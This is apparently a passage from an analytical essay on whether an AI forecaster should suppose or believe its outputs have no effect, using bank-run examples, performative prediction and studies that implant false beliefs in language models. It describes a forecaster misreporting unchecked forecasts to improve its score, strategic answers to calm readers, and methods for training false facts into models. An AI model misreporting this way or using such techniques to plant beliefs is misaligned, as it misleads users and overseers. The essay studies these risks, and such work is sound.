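Ignorance could still serve as a second safeguard. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* argues that even if a model acquired a dangerous tendency to plan, it couldn't act on that tendency without information about how the model affects the world. This argument has some force, because nobody can yet guarantee that training never produces such tendencies by accident. But commenters pointed out that selection can shape behaviour without any knowledge. If some forecasting projects happen to have biases that help them keep their funding, they will outlast the others, much as bacteria evolve resistance without understanding antibiotics. The author replied that this kind of selection is less worrying than a system that plans ahead, and easier to control.

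Another commenter questioned whether self-knowledge is the right thing to remove. Storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in a system's memory doesn't make the system an agent, and a system that chooses its text for the predicted consequences is an agent even without that sentence. On this view, agency depends on how a system selects its outputs, which is what consequence-invariant training is meant to control.

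Even a system with no dangerous tendencies can cause a practical problem. For a year, the newspaper has asked it, "How likely is a run?", and received 0.18. The editors have learned to treat this as the risk apart from any effect of a forecast. After retraining, the answer to the same question is 0.42, because the system now accounts for the coin toss that may put a warning in the paper. The bank is no weaker, but the editors could easily conclude that it is in trouble.

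A newspaper that had put the assumption into the question, by asking how likely a run is if nothing appears in print, would see no such jump. The system would answer 0.18 both before and after retraining. Retraining teaches it that a warning raises the chance of a run to 0.66, but that has no bearing on a month without a warning.

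## Whether the two readings give different answers

Before the newspaper has printed anything, a Predictor that supposes its outputs have no effect will give the same forecast for the bank as a system that falsely believes its own outputs have none. Asked about a month without a warning, both return the no-release baseline of 0.18. The Predictor uses the figures for such a month because the question specifies that nothing is published, while the false believer uses them because it believes they hold in every month.

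Whatever numbers are chosen, the answers agree whenever the question is about the situation without an effect, the two causal models differ only in what a release does, and none of the evidence reflects the system's own outputs. For example, a newspaper couldn't tell the two systems apart if it tested them before publishing any forecasts and asked only about months without one.

The two systems still agree when other evidence arrives. Suppose an auditor files a critical report, which is twice as likely for a weak bank as for a sound one. The odds that the bank is weak rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 1/3, and both systems raise their forecast to 0.23. Their answers differ if the newspaper asks the plain question, to which the Predictor answers 0.42 when a coin toss decides whether a warning appears. They can also differ on the no-effect question itself.

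### Where the figures for a quiet month come from

A system whose model has no variable for warnings has to learn its figures from whatever months are in its data. Suppose it learned from a region where a rating agency issued warnings about half the banks, chosen at random, and depositors reacted as they would to the newspaper. Weak banks then had runs in 70% of months, halfway between 50% and 90%, and sound banks in 35%. The system's answer for the newspaper's bank is

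0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.42.

This is an average over months with and without a warning, though the editors might mistake it for a forecast unaffected by any warning. A Predictor that has the variable can separate the two kinds of month in the same data, and still gives 0.18.

A system that has the variable but believes its own releases do nothing may also need to explain why they do nothing, and that explanation can change its answers to other questions. If it believes that depositors ignore the newspaper, it will conclude that they ignore the newspaper's columnist too. In the invented town where a columnist's guess replaces a missing forecast, that system would answer 0.20 for a month without its forecast, when the correct answer is 0.30.

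### After a warning and a run

Now suppose the two models do agree about quiet months. The editor tosses a coin, prints a warning, and a run follows. The bank survives on an emergency loan, and its underlying condition doesn't change.

On the correct model, a run after a warning says little about the bank, because warnings cause runs at sound banks too. The chance was 0.9 if the bank is weak and 0.6 if it is sound, so the run multiplies the odds of weakness by only 1.5. The false believer uses 0.5 and 0.1, so it multiplies the odds by 5:

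- Correct model: P(weak | warning, run) = 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.
- False believer: P(weak | run) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

The false believer attributes the warning's effect to the bank. If the newspaper then asks about another such month with nothing published, the correct model gives 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.1, or about 0.21, and the false believer gives about 0.32. The answers differ even though the question is about the no-effect situation, the one case where a belief in "no effect" might have seemed harmless.

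A calm month after the warning would not have corrected the error. On the correct model, the probability that a bank is weak falls to 0.06 if it gets through a warning without a run. The false believer finds the calm unsurprising and lowers its estimate only to 0.12, so it overestimates the probability of weakness whether or not there is a run. Weighted by how often each outcome really happens, the correct model's estimates average 0.2, as they should before anyone knows the outcome, while the false believer's average rises to 0.41 after a single warning.

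### Infer, intervene, predict

The correct calculation follows a procedure that Judea Pearl set out for counterfactual questions. Its steps usually go by the names abduction, action and prediction, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats them as the definition of a counterfactual in a causal model. For the bank they are:

1. **Infer the past.** Use everything that happened, including the warning, to update beliefs about the hidden facts. The probability that the bank is weak becomes 0.27.
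2. **Intervene.** Set the release to "nothing published" and leave the inferred facts alone.
3. **Predict.** Work out the chance of a run from those facts under the changed release, which gives 0.21.

The order of inferring and intervening matters. If a designer intervenes first, removing the warning from last month as well as from next month, the run looks like a run in a quiet month, which is strong evidence of a weak bank. The probability of weakness is then 0.56 and the forecast is 0.32, the same numbers the false believer gets. The false believer's mistake therefore amounts to intervening before inferring. Skipping the inference step, called abduction, gives 0.18 again, because the calculation then ignores the run. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out, the procedure without abduction answers only a question about an intervention.

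The order also prevents a contradiction when the newspaper asks about the past. "Would last month's run have happened if we had printed nothing?" combines the evidence that a warning appeared with the supposition that none did. Conditioning on both together would mean dividing zero by zero. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) gives an example with the same conflict, in which the sprinkler was on and the ground was slippery, and the question is whether the ground would have been slippery with the sprinkler off. Pearl's procedure can handle such questions because it uses the evidence to update beliefs about hidden causes before it applies the supposition.

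The answer about last month requires more than the table of chances. Suppose each month has a level of calm among depositors, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and a run happens when calm is below the chance in the table. At a sound bank with a warning, that means a calm below 0.6. Without the warning it would have had to be below 0.1, so only one in six of those runs would have happened anyway. At a weak bank the figure is five in nine. Weighted by how likely each state of the bank now is, the chance that last month's run would have happened without the warning is 0.27. (That this equals the probability of weakness is a coincidence of the numbers.)

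If the model instead drew a new level of calm for the imagined month, the answer would be 0.21. The two versions agree about every intervention and differ only on the counterfactual. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that such pairs of models exist. So even plentiful data on the effects of warnings may not settle whether a particular warning caused a particular run.

With last month's calm held fixed, the false believer gives the run a probability of 1. Its rule for runs doesn't involve the warning, so removing the warning doesn't change its answer. If an editor asked whether the paper was to blame, the false believer would say that the run was certain to happen anyway.

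Learned models can also fail at the inference step without any false belief about themselves. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) concerns models that generate video of what would have happened if a car had acted differently. Proper counterfactual prediction uses the recording of what happened, so that the other drivers move as they did. Direct prediction uses only the earlier footage and the new action, so the model may generate different traffic. The survey *World Models* (2026) likewise requires the real and imagined sequences to share the same inferred state and differ only in the action. A Predictor could therefore interpret "suppose nothing was published" correctly and still give a poor answer about last month because it had inferred the bank's state incorrectly.

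### What another warning would do

When asked about the effect of a new warning, the correct model gives 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.68, while the false believer still gives 0.32. This matters for safety because the Scaffold in the 2026 design relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues measure a release's harm by the rise in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The Scaffold compares the log-odds of harm if it releases the answer with the log-odds if it releases nothing, counts any fall as zero, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. If the harm is a run and the answer would trigger a warning, the correct model gives a rise of 0.76 − (−1.33), or about 2.09, so the warning multiplies the odds of a run by about eight. The false believer gives a rise of 0 for this and every other release,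 so a Scaffold that relied on it would never withhold an answer.

### Retraining on outcomes that the forecasts changed

One warning moved the false believer's estimate for a quiet month from 0.18 to 0.32. Repeated retraining can move it much further. Suppose the newspaper now prints a forecast of the month's withdrawals, in millions. Depositors withdraw 10 million for reasons of their own, plus half of whatever figure they read:

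withdrawals = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

Without a forecast, withdrawals are 10. Take a system that treats withdrawals as independent of its forecasts and always predicts last month's figure. It begins with 10, the figure from a month before it was in use:

| Month | Forecast | Withdrawals | Withdrawals if nothing had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 10 |
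| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 10 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The gap between the forecast and 20 million halves every month, and after ten rounds of retraining it is below 0.01 million. The forecasts are then almost perfect, and each new month's withdrawals seem to confirm that depositors withdraw 20 million whatever the newspaper prints. If the editors ask about a month without a published forecast, the system predicts 20 million, twice the correct figure. Self-exclusion was supposed to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, but it produces one when the system holds it as a belief and is repeatedly retrained.

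A Predictor with a variable for the printed forecast can learn how withdrawals depend on the forecast from the first two rows, if it assumes that the effect is linear and that nothing else changed. The forecast rose by 5 million and withdrawals rose by 2.5 million, so each million in the forecast adds half a million to withdrawals. Subtracting half of the first forecast from the first month's withdrawals of 15 million leaves 10 million. The Predictor's no-effect answer is 10 million in the first month and in every later month.

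### Performative stability

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of retraining in general. It gives the example of a lender that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. In the withdrawals example, the forecast of 20 is stable, unlike the forecast of 10.

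They also prove when retraining reaches such a point. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε says how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the model changes by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, which says how firmly the data pull the model towards one best value.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the withdrawals example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, as in the table. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so developers stop once the updates are small enough. Developers who watch only the size of the updates would therefore conclude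 that the false believer had finished training.

Convergence can fail when the condition does not hold. If depositors withdraw 10 million *minus* the forecast, perhaps because an alarming figure prompts the central bank to help, then ε is 1 and the system forecasts 10, 0, 10, 0 forever. A system that instead forecasts the average of all withdrawals since its first forecast would go 10, 0, 5 and then stay at 5. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show more generally that retraining on earlier datasets as well as the latest one reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems. But reaching a stable point does not correct a false belief. In this example the no-effect answer is still 10, and the system has settled at 5.

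A stable forecast also differs from the forecast with the lowest loss after publication. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, where the model has a single parameter for how far its prediction departs from one half. If the underlying bias and the effect strength are both 0.2, a model fitted to the coin as it would be without predictions has a parameter of 0.2. Retraining converges to 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, the same form as 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 for the bank. The loss is lowest at 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.33, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining on past outcomes doesn't by itself move the model toward that lower loss. Comparing deployed models by their later accuracy would, so consequence-invariant training forbids it. This ban doesn't prevent the false believer's drift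 to 20, which happened without anyone rewarding it for influence.

### Learning when the truth is ruled out

The false believer's inferences are misspecified in the sense of *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), since no theory it considers lets a forecast affect depositors. More data will not lead it to the truth. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that a learner in this position generally settles on whichever of its theories best fits the data.

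Robert Berk's result of 1966, as Esponda and Pouzo (2014) present it in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, is that a learner in this position comes to favour whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For an event that really happens with probability p, and to which a hypothesis gives probability q, it is

K = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

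K is zero if q equals p and grows as q differs more from p. After t observations, the odds between two hypotheses shift toward the one closer to p by a factor of roughly e^(t × d), where d is the difference between their K values, so the probability of the closer one approaches 1.

Suppose a false believer has to estimate what share of a region's banks are weak, and the newspaper prints a warning about every bank. In truth a fifth are weak, and 66% of the banks have runs. The system is certain that weak banks have runs half the time and sound banks a tenth of the time, so no share of weak banks can produce 66%. The closest it can get is 50%, by concluding that every bank is weak. That hypothesis has a K of about 0.05, compared with 0.56 for the true share of one fifth. Data from ten banks typically shift the odds by a factor of about 160 in favour of the wrong hypothesis.

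Berk's result covers a learner that only observes, and Esponda and Pouzo extend it to learners whose actions help produce their data. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each learner acts optimally given its beliefs, and it favours the hypotheses that best fit the data its actions generate. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. Forecasting 20 is an equilibrium of this kind, because 20 is the best forecast for a system that expects withdrawals of 20, and that expectation best fits what happens when the newspaper prints 20.

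One of their examples involves a government that overlooks the public's forecasts. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected, but the government thinks that any inflation lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 5% when inflation is fully expected, and that each point of surprise inflation cuts it by half a point. Under their equations, the government settles on inflation of 2.5%. People expect this, so unemployment stays at 5% on average. Random surprises still lower unemployment, which the government takes as proof that inflation lowers it, and it calculates that ending inflation would push unemployment up to 6.25%. In fact unemployment would remain at 5%, because the public would expect the change.

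Nothing in the data contradicts the government's error or the forecast of 20, unlike the errors in the region of "weak" banks. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) separates the two cases. A self-confirming equilibrium requires beliefs that match what the learner observes, while a Berk-Nash equilibrium requires only the best available fit, even if the data refute it. This matters to developers because they can detect an error only when the data contradict it. A system that keeps forecasting runs at 50% of banks when 66% have them is visibly miscalibrated. One whose forecast of 20 comes true has a perfect record, and its error appears only in its answers about months without a forecast. Esponda and Pouzo point out that such errors last because the fit counts only actions the learner takes, so it limits beliefs about untried actions only through the model's assumptions.

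Recent work describes which errors persist as agents learn. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) studies a society that is certain of a wrong value for one feature of its economy but uncertain about another. Its beliefs about the second feature settle at Berk-Nash values, much as the false believer's certainty about warnings distorts its estimate of the banks. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the set of points at which such learning can end. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites Lanzani's (2025) finding that even an agent aware that its model may be wrong can fall into cycles of behaviour.

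A system can also make the opposite mistake and credit its outputs with effects they lack. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Performance varies by luck, so students usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, though neither has any effect. A Predictor with a release variable could make this mistake if the newspaper printed warnings mainly about banks already in trouble and the Predictor overlooked this. It would then underestimate the number of runs in a quiet month, because it would attribute to the warnings runs that weak banks would have had anyway.

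### How the 2026 design tries to avoid this

Bengio and colleagues' design guards against the drift to 20 by numbering each set of releases according to the dataset behind it, so a release that cannot influence its own system's training data can still influence later records. When developers retrain on a larger dataset, the new model can therefore treat the first system's printed forecast of 10 as a cause of the 15 million that followed, and need not explain the extra 5 million as a change in the depositors.

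The design also requires that at least one causal model in the system's range be correct. This would rule out the kind of error Berk described, since a correct model always fits at least as well as any other. The argument given for this requirement is that the models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, so they should be able to express every known scientific theory. But that argument applies to the ideal target of training. A finite neural network might never learn to use the release variable, and it would then behave like a misspecified model even if its prior allowed a correct one.

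Including a correct model in the range doesn't help if the data can't distinguish it from the others. Suppose the newspaper has printed 20 every month for years. Withdrawals would be 20 million whether they equalled 10 million plus half the forecast or 12 million plus 0.4 times the forecast. If depositors gradually changed from the first pattern to the second, the records wouldn't show it, and the Predictor might go on giving 10 as the no-release baseline after it had become 12. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data become informative enough in the long run, but a system that always publishes its stable forecast may produce data that don't. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a trade-off of this kind between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They also warn that a sample can misleadingly make predictions come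 true while the wider population acts against them, as might happen if the newspaper judged its forecasts only by what its own subscribers did.

Occasional random erasures, like those of the counterfactual oracle, would reveal the change from 10 to 12.

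## What an answer given under the assumption tells its reader

The newspaper asks how likely a bank run is if it prints nothing, and the system returns 18%. The editor finds this alarming and prints "18% risk of a run" on the front page as a warning. The warning raises the chance of a run to 66%, so depositors are reading a number far below the risk they now face. Whether the system made a mistake depends on what its 18% meant.

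If the assumption is read as part of a counterfactual question, the system's answer was that the probability of a run within a month is 0.18 if nothing appears in print. That answer was correct when the system gave it, and it is still correct after the front-page story has caused a run. But a depositor who takes it as a forecast for this month will be misled, even though the statement is true. A car dealer can mislead a winter buyer in the same way by quoting an electric car's range with the heating off.

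On the belief reading, the system gives 0.18 as the chance of a run this month, whatever the newspaper prints. The answer is sincere, because the system's model contains no higher figure to withhold, but it is false, since a run would occur in about 66 of every 100 months with such a warning. The Predictor's answer is true but misleading, and a reader who sees only "18%" can't tell which of the two answers it is.

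Adding the words "if we print nothing" to the front page would make the Predictor's answer true. It would also make the false believer's answer true, at least until retraining distorts that estimate, but the false believer would still have no correct figure for a month with a warning.

Readers have some reason to assume they are getting a forecast, because LawZero writes that the Predictor aims to "accurately and neutrally model the world as it actually is". Once a warning has been issued, an answer about a month without one does not describe the actual world.

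### The accuracy objection

The forum critic who posted some twenty objections to the 2025 paper first argues that a system will predict less accurately if it assumes its words have no effect, because people want predictions in order to use them, and using them has effects. The critic adds that a world without the system also differs in subtler ways, because the electricity it uses, the chips it runs on and the scientists at its lab would all have been doing something else. That affects the economy and the weather, though the critic wonders whether the economic effects might even out.

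Economists had a version of the first worry long before AI. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern held that publishing an economic forecast with enough authority necessarily invalidates it, because people react to it. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it produces.

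Their reply defends published forecasts, though, and the no-release baseline answers a different question. Whether an answer is accurate depends on what it is estimating. For a month without a warning, 0.18 is exactly right and 0.66 is much too high. For a month with a warning, 0.66 is exactly right and 0.18 is much too low. Bengio and colleagues describe releases that meet their consistency condition as "more accurate", which is correct if the target is what happens after publication.

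The difference between the two targets is the gap:

gap = P(event | do(release)) − P(event | do(nothing published)).

For the bank and the front-page warning, the gap is 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48. The critic is right that using the baseline as a forecast produces an error, and the gap is the size of that error.

The point about electricity, chips and staff doesn't apply to this baseline, because the computers still run and the scientists still go to work if the Scaffold withholds one answer. It applies to the 2025 option of supposing that the system is absent from the world, but even that would barely change a weather forecast. Removing a data centre might, through a long chain of small disturbances, turn a wet day next spring dry. It might equally turn a dry day wet, and nobody could predict which, so a 0.3 chance of rain stays at about 0.3. Economic effects need not cancel out like this. In the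 invented town, the bank's loans to firms that build data centres changed the chance of a run by 0.05.

### When the gap is large

The gap is practically zero for tomorrow's rain, since a forecast makes people carry umbrellas but has almost no effect on the weather. It is exactly zero for whether a mathematical proof is valid. Slightly different questions on the same subjects can have a real gap. A published estimate that a conjecture is probably true may lead more mathematicians to work on it, and so raise the chance that somebody proves it this year. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.

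The gap is often large in markets, because the people who read the forecasts also set the prices. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the examples of models that guide stock traders and the property site Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for.

For elections, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple formula. If a forecaster announces that one candidate is nearly certain to win, that candidate's supporters may stay at home, which makes the result closer. Write p for the candidate's chance without a forecast and q for the published forecast. The chance after publication is then

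s × 0.5 + (1 − s) × p, where s = 4 × (q − 0.5)².

The number s is 0 for a forecast of one half and 1 for a forecast of certainty, so more extreme forecasts push the race more strongly towards an even contest. Suppose a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing 0.9 makes s equal to 0.64 and lowers the chance to about 0.64, a gap of −0.26. For a candidate with a 0.6 chance, publishing 0.6 changes the chance by less than 0.01. The formula is a stylised assumption about voters, not based on election data, but it shows that the gap can depend heavily on the number published. To publish a forecast that remains correct after publication, a forecaster would have to give the first candidate about 0.78, which differs from both the 0.9 chance without a forecast and the 0.64 chance after publishing 0.9.

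The same work has a second formula, for self-fulfilling forecasts such as those of inflation, in which the chance moves a fixed fraction of the way from p towards q. If somebody publishes p itself, the chance stays at p and there is no gap, even if the fraction is large. A forecaster can therefore strongly influence an event and still publish the baseline without making it wrong.

Forecasts about AI would probably have a large gap if people trusted the forecaster. Suppose the Predictor gave a high probability that some company will automate AI research within two years. Governments might tighten the rules, which could delay automation, and rival companies might speed up to get there first, which could hasten it. Even the sign of the gap is therefore uncertain. Questions like this are also among those people would most want to ask such a system.

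### Which number a decision needs

The reply about targets does not fully answer the accuracy objection. Suppose a firm keeps its wage money at the bank. Moving it today would cost 30,000, and a run would cost the firm 100,000. If the chance of a run is 0.18, leaving the money there has an expected cost of 18,000, so the treasurer leaves it. With the warning on the front page, the chance is 0.66 and the expected cost is 66,000, so the treasurer should have moved it. The 0.18 was correct for a month without a warning, but the treasurer needed the probability given what the newspaper had actually done.

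The editor has to compare 0.18 with 0.66 before deciding whether to print. The no-release baseline is the right number for deciding about a release, as the Scaffold does when it checks a release for harm. For most other decisions, it is at best one input.

Some predictions are made in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of estimating a patient's chance of a medical condition so that doctors can prevent it. To decide whether to treat the patient, a doctor needs both the risk with treatment and the risk without it, each labelled with the treatment it assumes. Suppose these risks are 0.1 and 0.4. If doctors always treat patients whom the system flags, the forecast of what will happen to a flagged patient is 0.1, and a doctor who reads only "0.1" may send the patient home untreated. If doctors would notice and treat half of such patients without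 the system, the no-release baseline is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, which averages the two risks the doctor needs to compare.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies answers of this kind. In its example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing keeps cases low. If it is lower, they do nothing and cases soar. No single published probability can therefore be right. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" remains right when published, because the forecast here affects the number of cases only through the policy.

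They prove that if a forecaster knows only the causal diagram, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast influences the outcome only through the stated action, and the action and outcome share no hidden cause. A bank forecast could easily fail this test. Suppose the newspaper publishes the chance of a run with and without a rescue by the central bank. Depositors will read both numbers and may queue before the central bank decides.

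### Honesty

A system can satisfy a strict definition of honesty and still leave its readers with false beliefs. Bengio and colleagues define an honest Predictor as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers must depend only on its starting assumptions, its range of models and its data, not on any preference about what the answers will cause.

Three systems can all return 0.18, but only two of them are honest. The first, the Predictor, is honest because it is answering a question about a month without a warning. The second knows that the newspaper will print a warning and that the chance of a run is therefore 0.66, but it returns 0.18 to keep depositors calm. That answer is strategic and therefore dishonest, even if the motive is kind. The third, the false believer, still counts as honest because it is reporting the only figure it has.

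The definition therefore settles whether a system is sincere, but not whether its answer is true of the world or whether the reader knows which question it answers. According to the published summary of a talk by Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie." (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The bare "18%" is true under the assumption but is stated without it, so it is neither a lie nor a simple refusal to answer.

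Whether leaving out the condition deceives anyone depends on who leaves it out and who is reading. An editor who wrote "if we print nothing" into the question knows what the answer means. If the newspaper's software adds those words without telling the journalists, they will take 0.18 for an ordinary forecast, though the Predictor has correctly answered the question it received. Deceiving somebody normally involves meaning to mislead them, and the Predictor is supposed to have no such aims. This doesn't excuse the software's designers, or an editor who knowingly prints the figure without its condition.

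The definition also covers only the Predictor, while readers see what the Scaffold releases. When the Scaffold picks the less harmful of two self-consistent forecasts, it is choosing a number because of its effects, even if it follows an audited rule. A reader who has heard only that the Predictor is honest could reasonably think that the number wasn't chosen this way, so the rule should be public too.

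### Stating the assumption

The simplest fix is to print "18% if we publish nothing". The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does something similar in an example Boeken and colleagues use, giving future temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. Bengio and colleagues already want every claim in the training data to carry a record of who made it. The Scaffold could likewise attach the assumption to the number, so that other software can't easily pass on one without the other. The label can still get lost when somebody shortens the headline, and it gives the treasurer no number to act on.

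Printing the baseline beside the value given release would help the treasurer, but the notice with both numbers is itself a release, and depositors may react to it differently. Take the simpler rule from earlier, in which the chance of a run is 0.1 with no forecast and 0.1 + 0.8p with a forecast of p in print. A single published forecast comes true at 0.5. Now suppose the newspaper prints "10% if we had published nothing, r now that we have", and that seeing the 10% halves the depositors' reaction to the second number. Then r must satisfy

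r = 0.1 + 0.4r,

which gives about 0.17. A newspaper that printed 10% beside 50% would have the second number badly wrong. The Predictor has to work it out for the exact notice that readers will see, whereas the 10% stays the same because it describes a month without any notice.

With two numbers, a reader can also see when withholding an answer is more dangerous than giving it. In their safety analysis, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that cases where silence carries risk need separate treatment. If a storm warning cuts the chance of deaths from 0.3 to 0.05, a reader who has both numbers can see why somebody should publish the warning, while 0.3 alone overstates the danger to people who have received it.

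Readers can check only one of the two numbers against events. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts for conditions that can still occur after publication from forecasts for conditions that can't. A no-release baseline, which predicts what happens if no forecast is published, is of the second kind once it is published, because publishing it makes its condition false. Such a baseline can be tested only when the newspaper prints nothing, for example after a random erasure.

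A forecaster can sometimes improve its score by misreporting the forecast for one option, so that the option isn't taken and the forecast is never checked. Suppose the central bank can offer a weak guarantee, which leaves a 0.5 chance of a run, or do nothing, which leaves a 0.9 chance. It takes whichever option has the lower forecast and scores the forecaster by squared error on that option. Honest forecasts lead to the guarantee and an expected error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives 0.95 for the guarantee and 0.9 for doing nothing, the central bank does nothing, the expected error falls to 0.09, and nobody finds out that the 0.95 was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general ensure correct forecasts here, even when the forecasts are conditional on the action. Consequence-invariant training would rule out scoring the Predictor this way, which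 would remove the motive to misreport the number that readers can't check but wouldn't make that number correct.

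## Whether trained language models keep a supposition apart from a belief

The counterfactual-question reading requires a network that can assume its outputs have no effect when answering one question, then drop that assumption for the next. The evidence on whether trained networks can do this is indirect. The main text of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains arguments and a mathematical safety bound but no experiments section. The relevant experiments used ordinary language models, not a Scientist AI. Some trained false facts into a model and tested how firmly it held them, while others put a false premise into a single question and tested whether the model followed it.

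### Training a false fact into a model

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) got language models to answer as though cakes should be baked at 450°F, rather than the 350°F common in recipes. They started with a detailed description of a world where the false claim is true. A language model then listed the kinds of documents that might mention the claim, wrote many examples of each kind and revised them for consistency. The researchers trained an existing model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were more of its original training text. Most experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

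On one definition, a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with it in a wide range of contexts, which is close to treating belief as a pattern of dispositions. By that standard, some results were mixed. After training on documents which said that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Haiku used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but it recognised that the law was false when it had to choose between the true and false accounts side by side. A forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, concludes that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, and that the main difficulty is measuring these tendencies.

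### How deep the false fact goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured this depth by checking whether a model uses the false fact in distantly related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its response to true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, in separate tests, they stated each fact in a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), using the most effective of 20 versions, or edited selected parts of the network directly.

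Training and prompting both affected tasks only distantly related to the claim. For example, a model that accepts the higher baking temperature should expect ovens to wear out sooner, and so estimate a higher maintenance budget for a bakery. Direct editing mostly did not produce such effects.

Models trained on a false fact usually kept it when challenged, and sometimes argued back, while models prompted with it often gave it up. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Extra reasoning time made little difference to a trained Qwen3-32B model, which reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

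Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant beliefs, so they count it as a failure when prompted models back away from the claims they were given. Self-exclusion needs roughly that behaviour, because a Predictor must apply its assumption fully and still be able to drop it.

One of their control experiments comes closer to testing a supposition. They told the model that a claim was false and asked it to pretend the claim was true. The model did so when answering ordinary questions, but mostly stopped when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. This suggests that it still had access to the information that the claim was false. But the instruction to pretend was still in force, so models may also abandon a supposition whenever a question invites careful thought.

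The internal measurements distinguish supposition from belief less well. A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained one on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. For most kinds of fact, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false, whether the false version came from training or only from a prompt. So if a probe classified "my outputs have no effect" as true while a Predictor answered a no-effect question, a developer would learn little about what the Predictor believes.

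A stricter probe did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every false event dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. Part of what the probes detected was a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, so the researchers suggest, only as a possibility, that the network represents some implanted facts partly as hypotheticals.

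How well a false belief can be implanted in a model depends largely on its plausibility. Invented recent events are easy to implant, while a belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law is fragile. The original model's probability for the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. "Nobody acts on my forecasts" contradicts no law of nature and is true of many forecasters, so it may be among the easier falsehoods to implant.

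### When training drops the word "suppose"

A Predictor trained on no-effect questions might learn the content of the assumption without learning that it was an assumption. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they trained models on documents that contained a false story, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, along with repeated warnings that it was false. The models learned the story anyway. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, the average rate of belief in a set of such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. When the same documents appeared in a prompt, models recognised that the claims were false, so they could evidently understand the warnings.

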